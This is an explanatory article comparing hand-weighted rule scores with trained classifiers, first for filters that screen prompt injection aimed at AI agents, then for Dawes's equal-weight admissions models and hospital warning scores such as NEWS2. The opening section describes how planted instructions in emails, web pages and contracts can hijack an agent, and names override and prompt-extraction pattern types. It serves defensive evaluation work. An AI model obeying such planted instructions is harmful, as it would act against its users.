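# When hand-weighted heuristic scoring beats learned classifiers for detecting manipulative inputs to AI agents

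## Two ways to screen what an agent reads

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks by using tools. If a user asks it to pay a bill that came by email, the model calls an email search. Software runs the search and adds the result to the model's context, which is the running text from which the model produces its next step. The model then calls the next tool, and the process repeats until the task is finished. Other people write much of the text in the context, including email senders, web page owners and sellers who name products in online catalogues.

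Anyone who writes text that an agent reads can plant instructions in it. Prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads. The attack is possible because the developer's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model as one string. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that summarises documents. The program pastes each document after the developer's request for a summary, so a document that ends by cancelling the request and asking for something else can control the output. An attack on an agent can do more harm, because an agent can send messages and move money. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) examines contract review, where the attacker is the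 other party to the deal and the model has to read the whole contract closely.

Such text already exists on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from a public archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages. Most of it does not work very well. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

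The easiest defence to add is a filter between the tools and the context, because neither the agent nor the model has to change. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a filter that scores every tool output before the agent receives it. If the score is too high, the software drops the output, or stops the task and asks a person. The filter usually judges each piece of text separately, with no memory of earlier inputs and no information about what the model would have done next.

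Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that open-source filters have converged on packs of hand-written patterns and on classifiers trained on labelled attacks, sometimes with a lookup against stored attacks as well. Some products ship both. Meta's toolkit, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) present in *LlamaFirewall*, combines a trained detector with scanners that any developer can write as regular expressions, which are search patterns that cover several wordings at once. (A full-size LLM can also act as the filter, at a much higher cost per input.)

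### Rules with points

A hand-weighted score is a sum of points over the rules that fire on an input, where a person has chosen the points. Number the rules 1 to n. Let xᵢ be 1 if rule i matches the input and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the points for rule i. The score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

and the filter flags the input when s reaches a threshold T.

Suppose a filter gives 5 points to a phrase that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions, 3 points to text styled so that people cannot see it, and 2 points to a sentence addressed to an AI system, and flags any text that scores at least T = 5. An invisible sentence addressed to an AI scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the filter flags it. The same sentence scores 2 if it is visible, and passes. A news article that quotes the "ignore earlier instructions" phrase scores 5, so the filter raises a false alarm.

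Many real filters are simpler than this. The rule-based detector that Shire and Kim (2026) include in *PIDS-Bench*, a test suite for injection detectors, has patterns for phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. It flags an input if any pattern matches, and Shire and Kim describe it as having no scoring or weighting. It still fits the formula if every wᵢ and T are set to 1, because the score then counts the rules that matched and reaches the threshold exactly when at least one did. Weights that are all 1 are called unit weights, and they make every rule count equally. Raising T to 2 would require at least two rules to match.

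The size of the weights makes no difference in an any-match filter. If one rule is worth 1 point and another 50, the verdicts at T = 1 are the same as if both were worth 1, because each rule can reach the threshold alone. Human judgement enters only through the choice and wording of the rules, so a good result for such a filter supports its patterns but is hardly evidence for hand-set weights.

The known weakness of patterns is paraphrase, since an attacker can avoid a match by saying the same thing in other words. Rule writers can reduce this weakness a little by adding variants. Khodayari and colleagues started from phrases in earlier research and incident reports, swapped in alternative verbs, targets and identities, and ended up with 3,963 distinct strings, which cover only foreseeable rewording.

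### Trained detectors

The usual trained detector is a small text encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Developers start with an encoder already trained on large amounts of general text, most often from the BERT or DeBERTa families, and add a final layer that outputs a probability of attack. They then fine-tune the network by running labelled attacks and harmless texts through it and adjusting its weights to bring the predictions closer to the labels. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections for fine-tuning, nearly all from 20 public datasets.

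The last layer of such a network is also a weighted sum, so part of the formula above still applies. But training, not a person, produces both the xᵢ and the wᵢ. A person sets only the threshold, which most makers leave at 0.5.

These networks have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, while the LLMs they protect have billions. Many accept only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which is roughly 400 English words. Longer documents have to be split into pieces. Heimann and colleagues, for example, flag a contract if any piece scores above the threshold.

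The same detectors recur across the published tests. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard dates from 2024. The second, documented on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, comes in sizes labelled 86M and 22M and sorts text into "benign" and "malicious". It also looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to break a model's own safety training and need not involve a third party. The ProtectAI detectors are fine-tuned DeBERTa models from the company Protect AI, with a first version in 2023 and a second in 2024.

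*PIGuard* (2025), by Li, Liu and colleagues, presents a later version of Li and Liu's InjecGuard, renamed PIGuard. They aimed to reduce over-defence, the flagging of harmless text because it shares words or form with attacks. They found that the second ProtectAI detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, apparently because it contained the word "ignore". To find such biases in their own trained model, they fed it every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token cannot be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias. They then had an LLM write 1,000 harmless texts around those tokens and added the texts to the training data.

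### Error rates when attacks are rare

At a given threshold, a filter's recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

Jacob and colleagues found that the first Prompt Guard, at its default threshold of 0.5, had 22.8% recall and a 2.9% FPR on their test data. To lower the FPR to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%. Because recall and FPR both change with the threshold, researchers often report recall at 1% FPR, the share of attacks caught when the threshold lets the filter flag 1% of harmless inputs. An any-match list has no threshold worth adjusting, so it has only one recall and one FPR. A fair comparison sets the trained detector's threshold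 to give the same FPR as the list.

One percent sounds small, but harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. Take a million inputs with one attack per 1,000, and two filters:

| | 80% recall, 1% FPR | 22% recall, 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 220 |
| Attacks missed | 200 | 780 |
| False alarms, of 999,000 harmless inputs | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7% | 18% |

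If p is the proportion of attacks, R is recall and F is the FPR, then the precision, or share of alarms that are right, is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). When p is tiny, the odds that an alarm is right are about p × R/F. For a given p, an alarm's credibility therefore depends on the ratio of recall to FPR, which is 80 for the high-recall filter and 220 for the quiet one. The quiet filter's figures are plausible. Heimann and colleagues tried five regular expressions on contracts and got 22.2% recall, with false alarms on 0.29% of one set of contracts and none of the other.

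This does not make the quiet filter better, because it misses nearly four in five attacks. Moving to the other filter catches 580 more attacks per million inputs and adds 8,991 false alarms, about 15 for each extra attack caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably aren't for one that summarises newsletters.

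Test sets with many attacks hide the problem. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the second ProtectAI detector had 95.25% accuracy, 99.74% recall and 91.59% precision on 20,000 prompts it had not trained on. Those numbers imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the FPR was about 9%. With the same recall and FPR but only one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 1% of the alarms would be right.

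On the open web, attacks are far rarer than one in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000, and at that rate a filter with 80% recall and a 1% FPR would be right in about one alarm in 1,550. They searched with a phrase list because a trained detector would have taken too much compute to run on a billion pages. The list matched 20,350 pages, and manual review confirmed injections in 9,676 of them. Nearly half the matches were real because its FPR was only about one in 112,000. Nobody reviewed the pages that matched nothing, so the list's recall is unknown and attacks must be at least somewhat more common than the count suggests. Google's security team met an "overwhelming number of false positive detections" in a similar scan, many of them in research papers and security articles about prompt injection. An agent's inbox may well hold a higher proportion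 of attacks than a random sample of the web, because attackers choose their targets.

False alarms also add up within a task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and a task reads ten of them, the filter wrongly stops the task about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At a 0.1% FPR, the figure is about 1%. Longer tasks are stopped more often. At a 1% FPR, the figure is about 3.5% for AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks that Liu uses, which averages 3.5 outputs per task, and 26% for a long contract cut into 30 pieces. These calculations assume that false alarms are independent. In practice, they tend to cluster in particular formats, so fewer tasks stop, but the same ones stop repeatedly.

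Recall is measured on a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who can probe the filter will lower that recall.

### Weights, features and whole systems

"Do hand-made scores beat trained models?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One comparison changes only the weights. It keeps the rules, and therefore every xᵢ, the same, and compares points that a person set with points that a computer fitted to labelled examples. Any difference in the results must then come from the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's work on admissions is an example of this comparison. He called a weighted sum an improper linear model if its weights were not fitted to the outcome data. Fitted weights can do worse when there are few examples, because they then reflect chance patterns in the sample.

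Another is about features, the xᵢ. To compare them, both classifiers should fit their weights to the same labelled data, one using hand-written rules as inputs and the other using features learned by an encoder. Shire and Kim's test suite comes close to this comparison. It includes encoders and a logistic regression (a fitted weighted sum) over single words and word pairs, all trained on the same 27,093 texts. The regression uses word counts computed by a fixed procedure, while the encoders learn their own features. Their any-match list differs from the encoders in both features and weights, so a gap between the list and an encoder can't be attributed to either one alone.

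The remaining comparison is between whole systems as installed. Heimann and colleagues ran their five patterns against eleven ready-made detectors. The two sides differed in nearly everything, including their features, their weights, the length of text they examined at a time, and the material used to develop them. Most of the detectors came out of work on chat messages, whereas contracts are full of legitimate commands. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a detector meets in use differ from those it was built or trained on. A buyer can use this kind of test to decide what to install today, but it cannot show that fitted weights are worse than hand-set ones, and a detector that lost might win after training on contracts.

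Each case below answers one of these questions. Dawes's equal weights worked on applicants' grades and test scores, where higher values already went with better outcomes. That success is no reason to expect five regular expressions to beat a neural network at analyzing contracts.

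## University admissions and the case for equal weights

In the spring of 1969, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students whom their department had admitted a few years earlier, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The department already had each student's Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grade point average (GPA), and an index of how selective the student's college was. An admissions office has to decide how to combine three such numbers to forecast the later rating.

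*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares several ways to choose the weights in a linear model. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit known outcomes, usually found by least-squares regression, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. An improper model can take its weights from intuition, a judge's habits or a random number generator, or it can weight every variable equally.

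Equal weights make sense only if the predictors share a scale, so Dawes first standardised them, subtracting each predictor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations were 70 points for the GRE and 0.2 for the GPA, an applicant with a GRE of 750 and a GPA of 3.3 would lead an applicant with 680 and 3.7 by one standard deviation on the GRE but trail by two on the GPA. Equal weights would therefore favour the second applicant. Standardising requires data on the applicants but not on how they later performed.

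Dawes measured accuracy by the correlation between forecast and outcome, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecast explains. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. Regression weights fitted on half the students and tested on the rest reached 0.38, and equal weights reached 0.48.

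The samples are small. The committee changed its rating scale over the years, so the 0.19 comes from only 23 students, and its standard error is about 0.2. The committee also admitted everyone in the sample, which narrows the range of its ratings and tends to lower their correlation with any other measure. The 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the gap between equal and fitted weights could easily be due to chance.

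### Five comparisons

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had compared this result with four others. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In two more, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 Illinois graduate students from 10 variables. In the last, a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, after the experimenters had set the values by a formula.

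| Outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Fitted, new cases | Fitted, same cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
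| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Researchers modeled a judge by fitting a regression to the judge's forecasts instead of the outcomes, then used the equation in the judge's place. It beat the judge in every row. Dawes at first supposed that the equation kept the judge's sound policy and removed the effects of headaches and boredom. If so, weights taken from experts should beat random ones. To test this, a research assistant generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, choosing only the signs by hand. On average they did about as well as the models of the experts, and Dawes (1972) wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that he had been wrong.

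Unit weights beat the average random model in every row, a result that is mathematically guaranteed. Every predictor's random weight has the same mean, so averaging the forecasts of all the random models gives the unit-weighted forecast. If several forecasts each correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it more strongly than the individual forecasts do on average.

The evidence against regression is much weaker than the evidence against the judges. Two of the rows concern the same 90 students, and the ellipses row has no figure for new cases, which leaves three usable comparisons between unit and fitted weights. Unit weights did better in two of them. Regression did clearly better in the psychiatric one, explaining 21% of the variance against 12%. It also had by far the most data there, with 78 patients per predictor, compared with 9 students per predictor at Illinois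 and about 18 in the half-sample at Oregon.

Every column still depended on human judgment, because people chose the predictors and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful information but failed to combine it into a predictive rating.

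Remus and Jenicke objected that correlation does not measure the consequences of mistakes. Dawes replied that a department with a fixed number of places needs only a good ranking, which correlation reflects well. That answers the objection for admissions but is less convincing for diagnosis, where someone has to choose a cut-off and a missed psychosis may do more harm than a false alarm. Two scores with the same correlation can perform differently at that cut-off.

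### Why the exact weights matter so little

If X and Y are uncorrelated standardised predictors, the score X + 2Y gives twice as much weight to Y, and 2X + Y gives twice as much to X. Each score has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so they still correlate at 4/5 = 0.80. Changing the sign of a weight has a larger effect, since the correlation between X + Y and X − Y is zero.

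Decision theorists call this insensitivity a flat maximum. With a single standardised predictor whose correlation with the outcome is r, the best forecast multiplies the predictor by r and has a mean squared error of 1 − r². If the multiplier is off by c, the mean squared error rises by c², so being off by 0.1 adds only 0.01. When r is 0.7, using a multiplier of 1.0 instead raises the mean squared error from 0.51 to 0.60, about 18%.

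Einhorn and Hogarth gave three reasons in 1975 why unit weights predict well on new cases. Unit weights don't use up any of the sample's information, as regression does with every weight it estimates. They have no sampling error, because they aren't estimated from the sample. And at worst they treat a weak predictor as equal to a strong one, whereas regression on a small sample can rank the weak one higher.

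Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to calculate the loss from using equal weights when the true weights are known. Suppose there are k uncorrelated standardised predictors, and each true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If every weight is set to 0.5 instead, each predictor adds a loss equal to the squared difference between its true weight and 0.5. Wainer integrated this squared difference over the interval, got 2 × (1/4)³/3 = 1/96, and concluded that the expected loss is less than k/96 of the variance.

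The integral omits the probability density, which is 2 on an interval of length one half. The correct figure is 1/48 per predictor, the variance of a uniform distribution of that width. With three predictors, the expected loss is 6.3% of the variance instead of 3.1%. James Laughlin published a comment on Wainer's article in 1978 and noted in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979) that Wainer had since tempered his view.

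Doubling the loss barely weakens the argument in the range Wainer chose. Three predictors with weights in that range explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights lose about a thirteenth of that. But Wainer also extends the theorem to any interval of the same width, where the argument can be weaker. If the true weights run from 0 to 0.5, the loss is still 1/48 per predictor, but each predictor explains only 1/12 of the variance on average, so equal weights lose a quarter of the explained variance. Wainer's advice to discard predictors with very small weights is therefore important.

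### Where fitted weights overtake unit weights

Unit weights add a fixed amount of error because the true weights aren't equal. Fitting the weights adds error that shrinks as data accumulate, so at some sample size the two errors are the same.

Suppose the outcome is

y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + e

where the p predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, and the noise e has variance σ². If someone forecasts with weights b₁ to bₚ, the expected squared error on a new case is

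σ² + Σ(bⱼ − βⱼ)²

Nobody can remove the σ². The sum is the extra error from using the wrong weights.

When regression fits p weights to n cases, the variance of each estimated weight is about σ²/(n − p − 1), so the extra error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

This is exact if the predictors follow normal distributions with known means.

Unit weights give every predictor the same weight c. The best c is the average of the true weights, β̄, and it leaves an extra error of S = Σ(βⱼ − β̄)², the spread of the true weights around their mean. Fitting c to the data adds a small term, because it is a regression with one predictor, the sum of the x's. The differences among the true weights act as additional noise in that regression. The extra error is

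S + (σ² + S) / (n − 2)

For ranking applicants, the scale c makes no difference and the second term disappears. Both matter when the forecast must be in the same units as the outcome.

Suppose five predictors have true weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and σ² = 0.45. The squared weights sum to 0.55, so the outcome has a variance of 1. The mean weight is 0.3, and the squared deviations from it sum to S = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. The expected squared prediction error exceeds σ² by 2.25/(n − 6) with fitted weights and by 0.10 + 0.55/(n − 2) with unit weights.

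| Training cases | Extra error, fitted weights | Extra error, unit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.169 |
| 15 | 0.250 | 0.142 |
| 24 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.101 |

Regression and unit weights have the same total error at exactly 24 cases, or about five per predictor. With 10 cases, regression's total error is 0.45 + 0.56 = 1.01, slightly worse than the 1.00 from ignoring the predictors and forecasting the average for everyone. With plenty of data, unit weights are moderately less accurate than regression, with forecasts that correlate 0.67 with the outcome, against a possible 0.74.

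The crossover moves a lot with the inputs. Halve all five true weights and let noise make up the difference, so that the best possible correlation falls to 0.37. The crossover rises from 24 cases to 144. Or keep the average at 0.3 but bring the weights closer together, from 0.2 to 0.4 in equal steps, and it rises to 90. Ignoring the small scaling term, the formula is roughly

n ≈ p + 1 + σ²p/S

so noise raises the crossover and differences among the true weights lower it. Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat unit weights. The three examples come out at about 5, 29 and 18 per predictor. The rule is reasonable for the kind of data psychologists have, but the ratio alone doesn't settle the question.

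### What unit weights need

Unit weights need the right signs above all. In the five-predictor example, they explain 45% of the variance in the outcome, but this falls to 5% if the strongest predictor has the wrong sign and to 34% if the weakest does. Wainer's rule is to leave out any predictor whose direction is in doubt.

Dawes also requires each predictor to keep the same sign throughout, so that a higher value goes with a higher outcome whatever the other predictors are. A higher GRE score, for instance, counts in favor of any applicant. If the best value of a predictor lies in the middle, the modeler has to recode it first, for example as distance from that value.

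Positive correlation among the predictors favors equal weights. If every pair correlates at ρ, the error added by ignoring the differences in weight falls from S to (1 − ρ)S, because predictors that rise and fall together can substitute for one another. The error added by fitting the weights stays at σ²p/(n − p − 1). With ρ = 0.5 and the same weights and noise as before, the point at which fitted weights overtake equal weights moves from 24 cases to 42. Negative correlations increase the error from equal weights, and the useful parts of the predictors partly cancel in the sum.

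Weak predictors hurt an equal-weight score because they count as much as strong ones. Adding five useless predictors to the five in the example halves the explained variance, from 45% to 22.5%. With enough data, regression would give the useless ones weights near zero. In his 1972 paper, Dawes left open when a predictor is too weak to be worth adding with equal weight. If the predictors are uncorrelated, adding one helps when its true weight is more than about half the average true weight of the predictors already in the score. The weakest predictor in the example, at 0.1, falls below that threshold, and dropping it raises the explained variance from 45% to 49%.

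The crossover formula also assumes that conditions haven't changed since the data were collected. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) gives drift as one reason why crude weights last. Its example is investment, where DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared optimised portfolios with putting an equal share into every asset. They estimated that an analyst with 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the optimised shares reliably did better. Portfolios are an extreme case, because returns are very noisy and the optimiser has to estimate how every pair of assets moves together. Unit weights can also go out of date if a predictor changes direction or if people who know how the score works change their behaviour to pass it.

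### Contests on many data sets

Dana and Dawes (2004) made the most sweeping recommendation in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*. They drew small calibration samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived several kinds of weights from each sample, and tested how well those weights predicted the whole set. The alternatives to regression included equal weights and correlation weights, which weight each predictor by its own correlation with the outcome. They advised against regression unless the errors were extremely small by social science standards or there were more than 100 cases per predictor.

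That threshold is at least five times what Dawes had suggested in 1979, but one that high is possible when the predictors are weak. If the true weights in the example were a quarter of their original size, the best possible correlation would be 0.19 and the crossover would come at 624 cases, or 125 per predictor. With predictors that weak, however, neither method could be very accurate.

*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (Minimally Sufficient, 2018) criticises the design because the test data included the calibration sample. This overlap probably doesn't undermine the result, since it favours the weights fitted to that sample. The blog's stronger objection is that the comparison shows an ordinary trade-off between bias and variance, in which a rigid method has a systematic error but varies little from sample to sample, while a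 flexible method is right on average but varies more. On that view, the result supports matching a method's flexibility to the amount of data, not a general rule against regression.

*Simpler Isn't Better* partly replicated the simulations and gave nearly the opposite advice. With the parameters restricted to a range plausible for social science, equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had found. It recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the parameters relate to one another. The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because a simulation has to assume some true weights, and that assumption alone can move the crossover from 24 cases to several hundred.

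Real data sets avoid this problem because nobody has to invent the weights. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assembled 20 of them in 1999, with between 3 and 18 predictors each, on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. The task was to say which of two objects had the higher value, such as which of two houses had sold for more. One of the simple methods was tallying, which counts the predictors that favor each object and picks the object with more. Tallying uses even less information than unit weights, because it counts one extra bedroom the same as five. Psychologists have used these data sets ever since to show simple rules beating regression on new cases. But the original simulations split each continuous predictor at its median into high and low, which removed detail that regression could have used.

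Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, ran a larger comparison on 63 data sets with 13 to 601 objects each. They trained the methods on one pair of objects at a time and never used an object twice. Tallying had to learn its signs from these pairs, which it can do quickly. If a predictor points the right way in 80% of pairs, one informative pair gives an 80% chance of getting its sign right, so its expected accuracy on a new pair is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After three informative pairs it is 74%, out of a possible 80%.

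Tallying was generally the most accurate method when training pairs were very few. But when the methods could learn from half of all the objects and had to predict the other half, the order changed:

| Method | Mean accuracy, trained on half the objects |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best (the most reliable predictor that distinguishes the two objects) | 74.3% |
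| Single best predictor | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Tallying came last, behind a method that used only one predictor. This result shows the crossover on real data. It also shows that the choice of method makes little difference on either side of the crossover, since the best and worst methods were 2.2 percentage points apart.

### Blending the two

Unit weights look good against ordinary regression partly because ordinary regression is a poor opponent in small samples. It believes whatever the sample tells it. Statisticians have had a remedy since 1970, ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

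‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first part is the sum of squared errors over the training cases. The second penalises large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. When θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, and their proportions approach those of correlation weights.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, built a version that becomes tallying instead when the penalty is very strong. They fixed the sign of each weight in advance. Without a penalty, the method is regression with those signs, and a very strong penalty makes the weights equal relative to one another. They tested it on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, with training sets of 10, 20 and 115 pairs. An intermediate penalty did best on every data set at every training size.

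They also found that regression beat tallying when it was given the signs. On these data, much of tallying's reputation came from regression getting signs wrong in small samples. The 24-case crossover is biased in the same way, because unit weights are given the correct signs while regression has to estimate them. An analyst who knows the signs well enough to use unit weights could also give them to the regression.

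Their test favored the flexible methods in some ways. They took the signs from the full data set, so the signs were always right, and they split pairs rather than objects into training and test sets. With 22 houses and 231 pairs, nearly every house in the test pairs had also appeared in training. Şimşek and Buckmann used different objects for training and testing. The best penalty is also easy to identify after seeing the test results, but an analyst with ten cases has to guess it.

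The case for blending doesn't depend on those details, though. In the five-predictor example at 24 cases, fitted and unit weights both have an extra error of 0.125. The overall scale accounts for 0.025 of it in each case. The remaining 0.10 is sampling noise for the fitted weights and bias for the unit weights. Averaging the two sets of weights halves both the noise and the bias. Since each contributes its squared value to the error, each contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.025, and together they add 0.05. The total extra error is then 0.075 or less. Fitted weights alone would need at least 36 cases to do as well, and unit weights never would, because their extra error stays above 0.10. Laughlin had worked out a formal version of this in 1979, a Bayesian regression that starts from equal weights and moves away from them as evidence accumulates.

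All of these methods require cases with known outcomes, which aren't always available. Dawes gives an example from Denver, where the police wanted to change their handgun ammunition in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, got policymakers to name what they cared about: stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three. The city council accepted it. The choice of weights had limited influence, because all but eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, and any set of positive weights would have picked one of those eight.

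## Hospital warning scores

Nurses in most British hospitals work out a hand-weighted score, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for each patient at least twice a day. It adds up points for abnormal bedside measurements, and the total determines how quickly a doctor or specialist team should come. NEWS dates from 2012, when hospitals were using many different scores. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version, NEWS2, which mainly changed the scoring of confusion and of patients with chronic lung disease.

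### Scoring one patient

NEWS2 uses six vital signs and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The last two columns score an invented patient.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 | 94 | 1 |
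| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or less than alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 | 38.4 | 1 |

The total is 7, which calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, although none of the readings is extreme. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review. Each band in the table is a rule xᵢ with its own points wᵢ. The bands can also score measurements whose healthiest value is in the middle. For example, low and high temperatures both add points. No vital sign can add more than 3 points, so NEWS is fairly close to equal weighting.

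In the original version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a single extreme reading, worth 3 points, triggered the same response as a total score of 5, so that part of the system worked like an any-match filter. A later analysis of patient records found that escalating care on one extreme reading would raise the workload by 40%, compared with waiting for a total of 5, and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. The Royal College of Physicians therefore downgraded the response to a single extreme reading, which now prompts a review by a ward doctor. The College also cites a study of nearly 104,000 admissions that compared NEWS with 44 sets of rules in which any one extreme reading triggers a call for help. NEWS separated patients by risk well, while the any-match rules produced many alarms.

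### Where the points came from

The working group behind NEWS reviewed the points in existing scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. It started from an earlier score that researchers had developed on 198,755 sets of observations from one hospital, and it checked NEWS on the same database. Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS)*, call NEWS "human-generated, trial and error-optimised", which seems fair. NEWS is not a pure case of hand-set weights, because the people who chose the points could see how well their choices predicted deaths.

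This also means that NEWS had an advantage when it beat 33 other scores on that database. Better evidence comes from *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020), which covers 1.5 million hospital stays in two US states. In that study, NEWS predicted death in hospital better than the other four point scores.

Some point scores look hand-weighted but are trained models with rounded weights. An analyst fits a regression to outcome data, divides the coefficients by a common unit and rounds the results. For example, coefficients of 0.38, 0.83 and 1.21, divided by 0.4, become 1, 2 and 3 points. A nurse can add these up as easily as NEWS points, but if the sample was too small, the points will carry the errors in the fitted coefficients.

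*Logistic early warning scores to predict death, cardiac arrest* compares NEWS with a score whose weights were fitted by logistic regression, in patients recovering from heart surgery. It measures performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers fitted the regression to 478,867 observations from 2014 to 2016. It reached an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for NEWS, a small improvement for that much data.

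qSOFA, a short score for suspected sepsis, combines equal weights with cut-offs taken from data. Its developers analysed about 850,000 hospital encounters with presumed infection. They settled on one point each for 22 or more breaths a minute, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state, with 2 points as the warning level. The patient above would score 1. In a study of 30,677 patients with suspected infection that the Royal College of Physicians cites, NEWS predicted bad outcomes better than qSOFA. The data behind qSOFA's cut-offs apparently didn't make up for using fewer measurements.

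### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses between 2019 and 2023. Three were point scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three, which the paper classes as AI, were commercial models: eCART, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index, from the hospital records company Epic Systems. Each score was used to predict whether a patient would die on the ward or be transferred from it to intensive care within 24 hours. At least one of these happened in 4.6% of stays.

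Edelson and colleagues drew one observation at random from each stay and repeated the draw 100 times, so patients with many readings didn't dominate the results. They also chose thresholds for the other scores to match the recall of NEWS at 5 points and its false alarms at 7 points.

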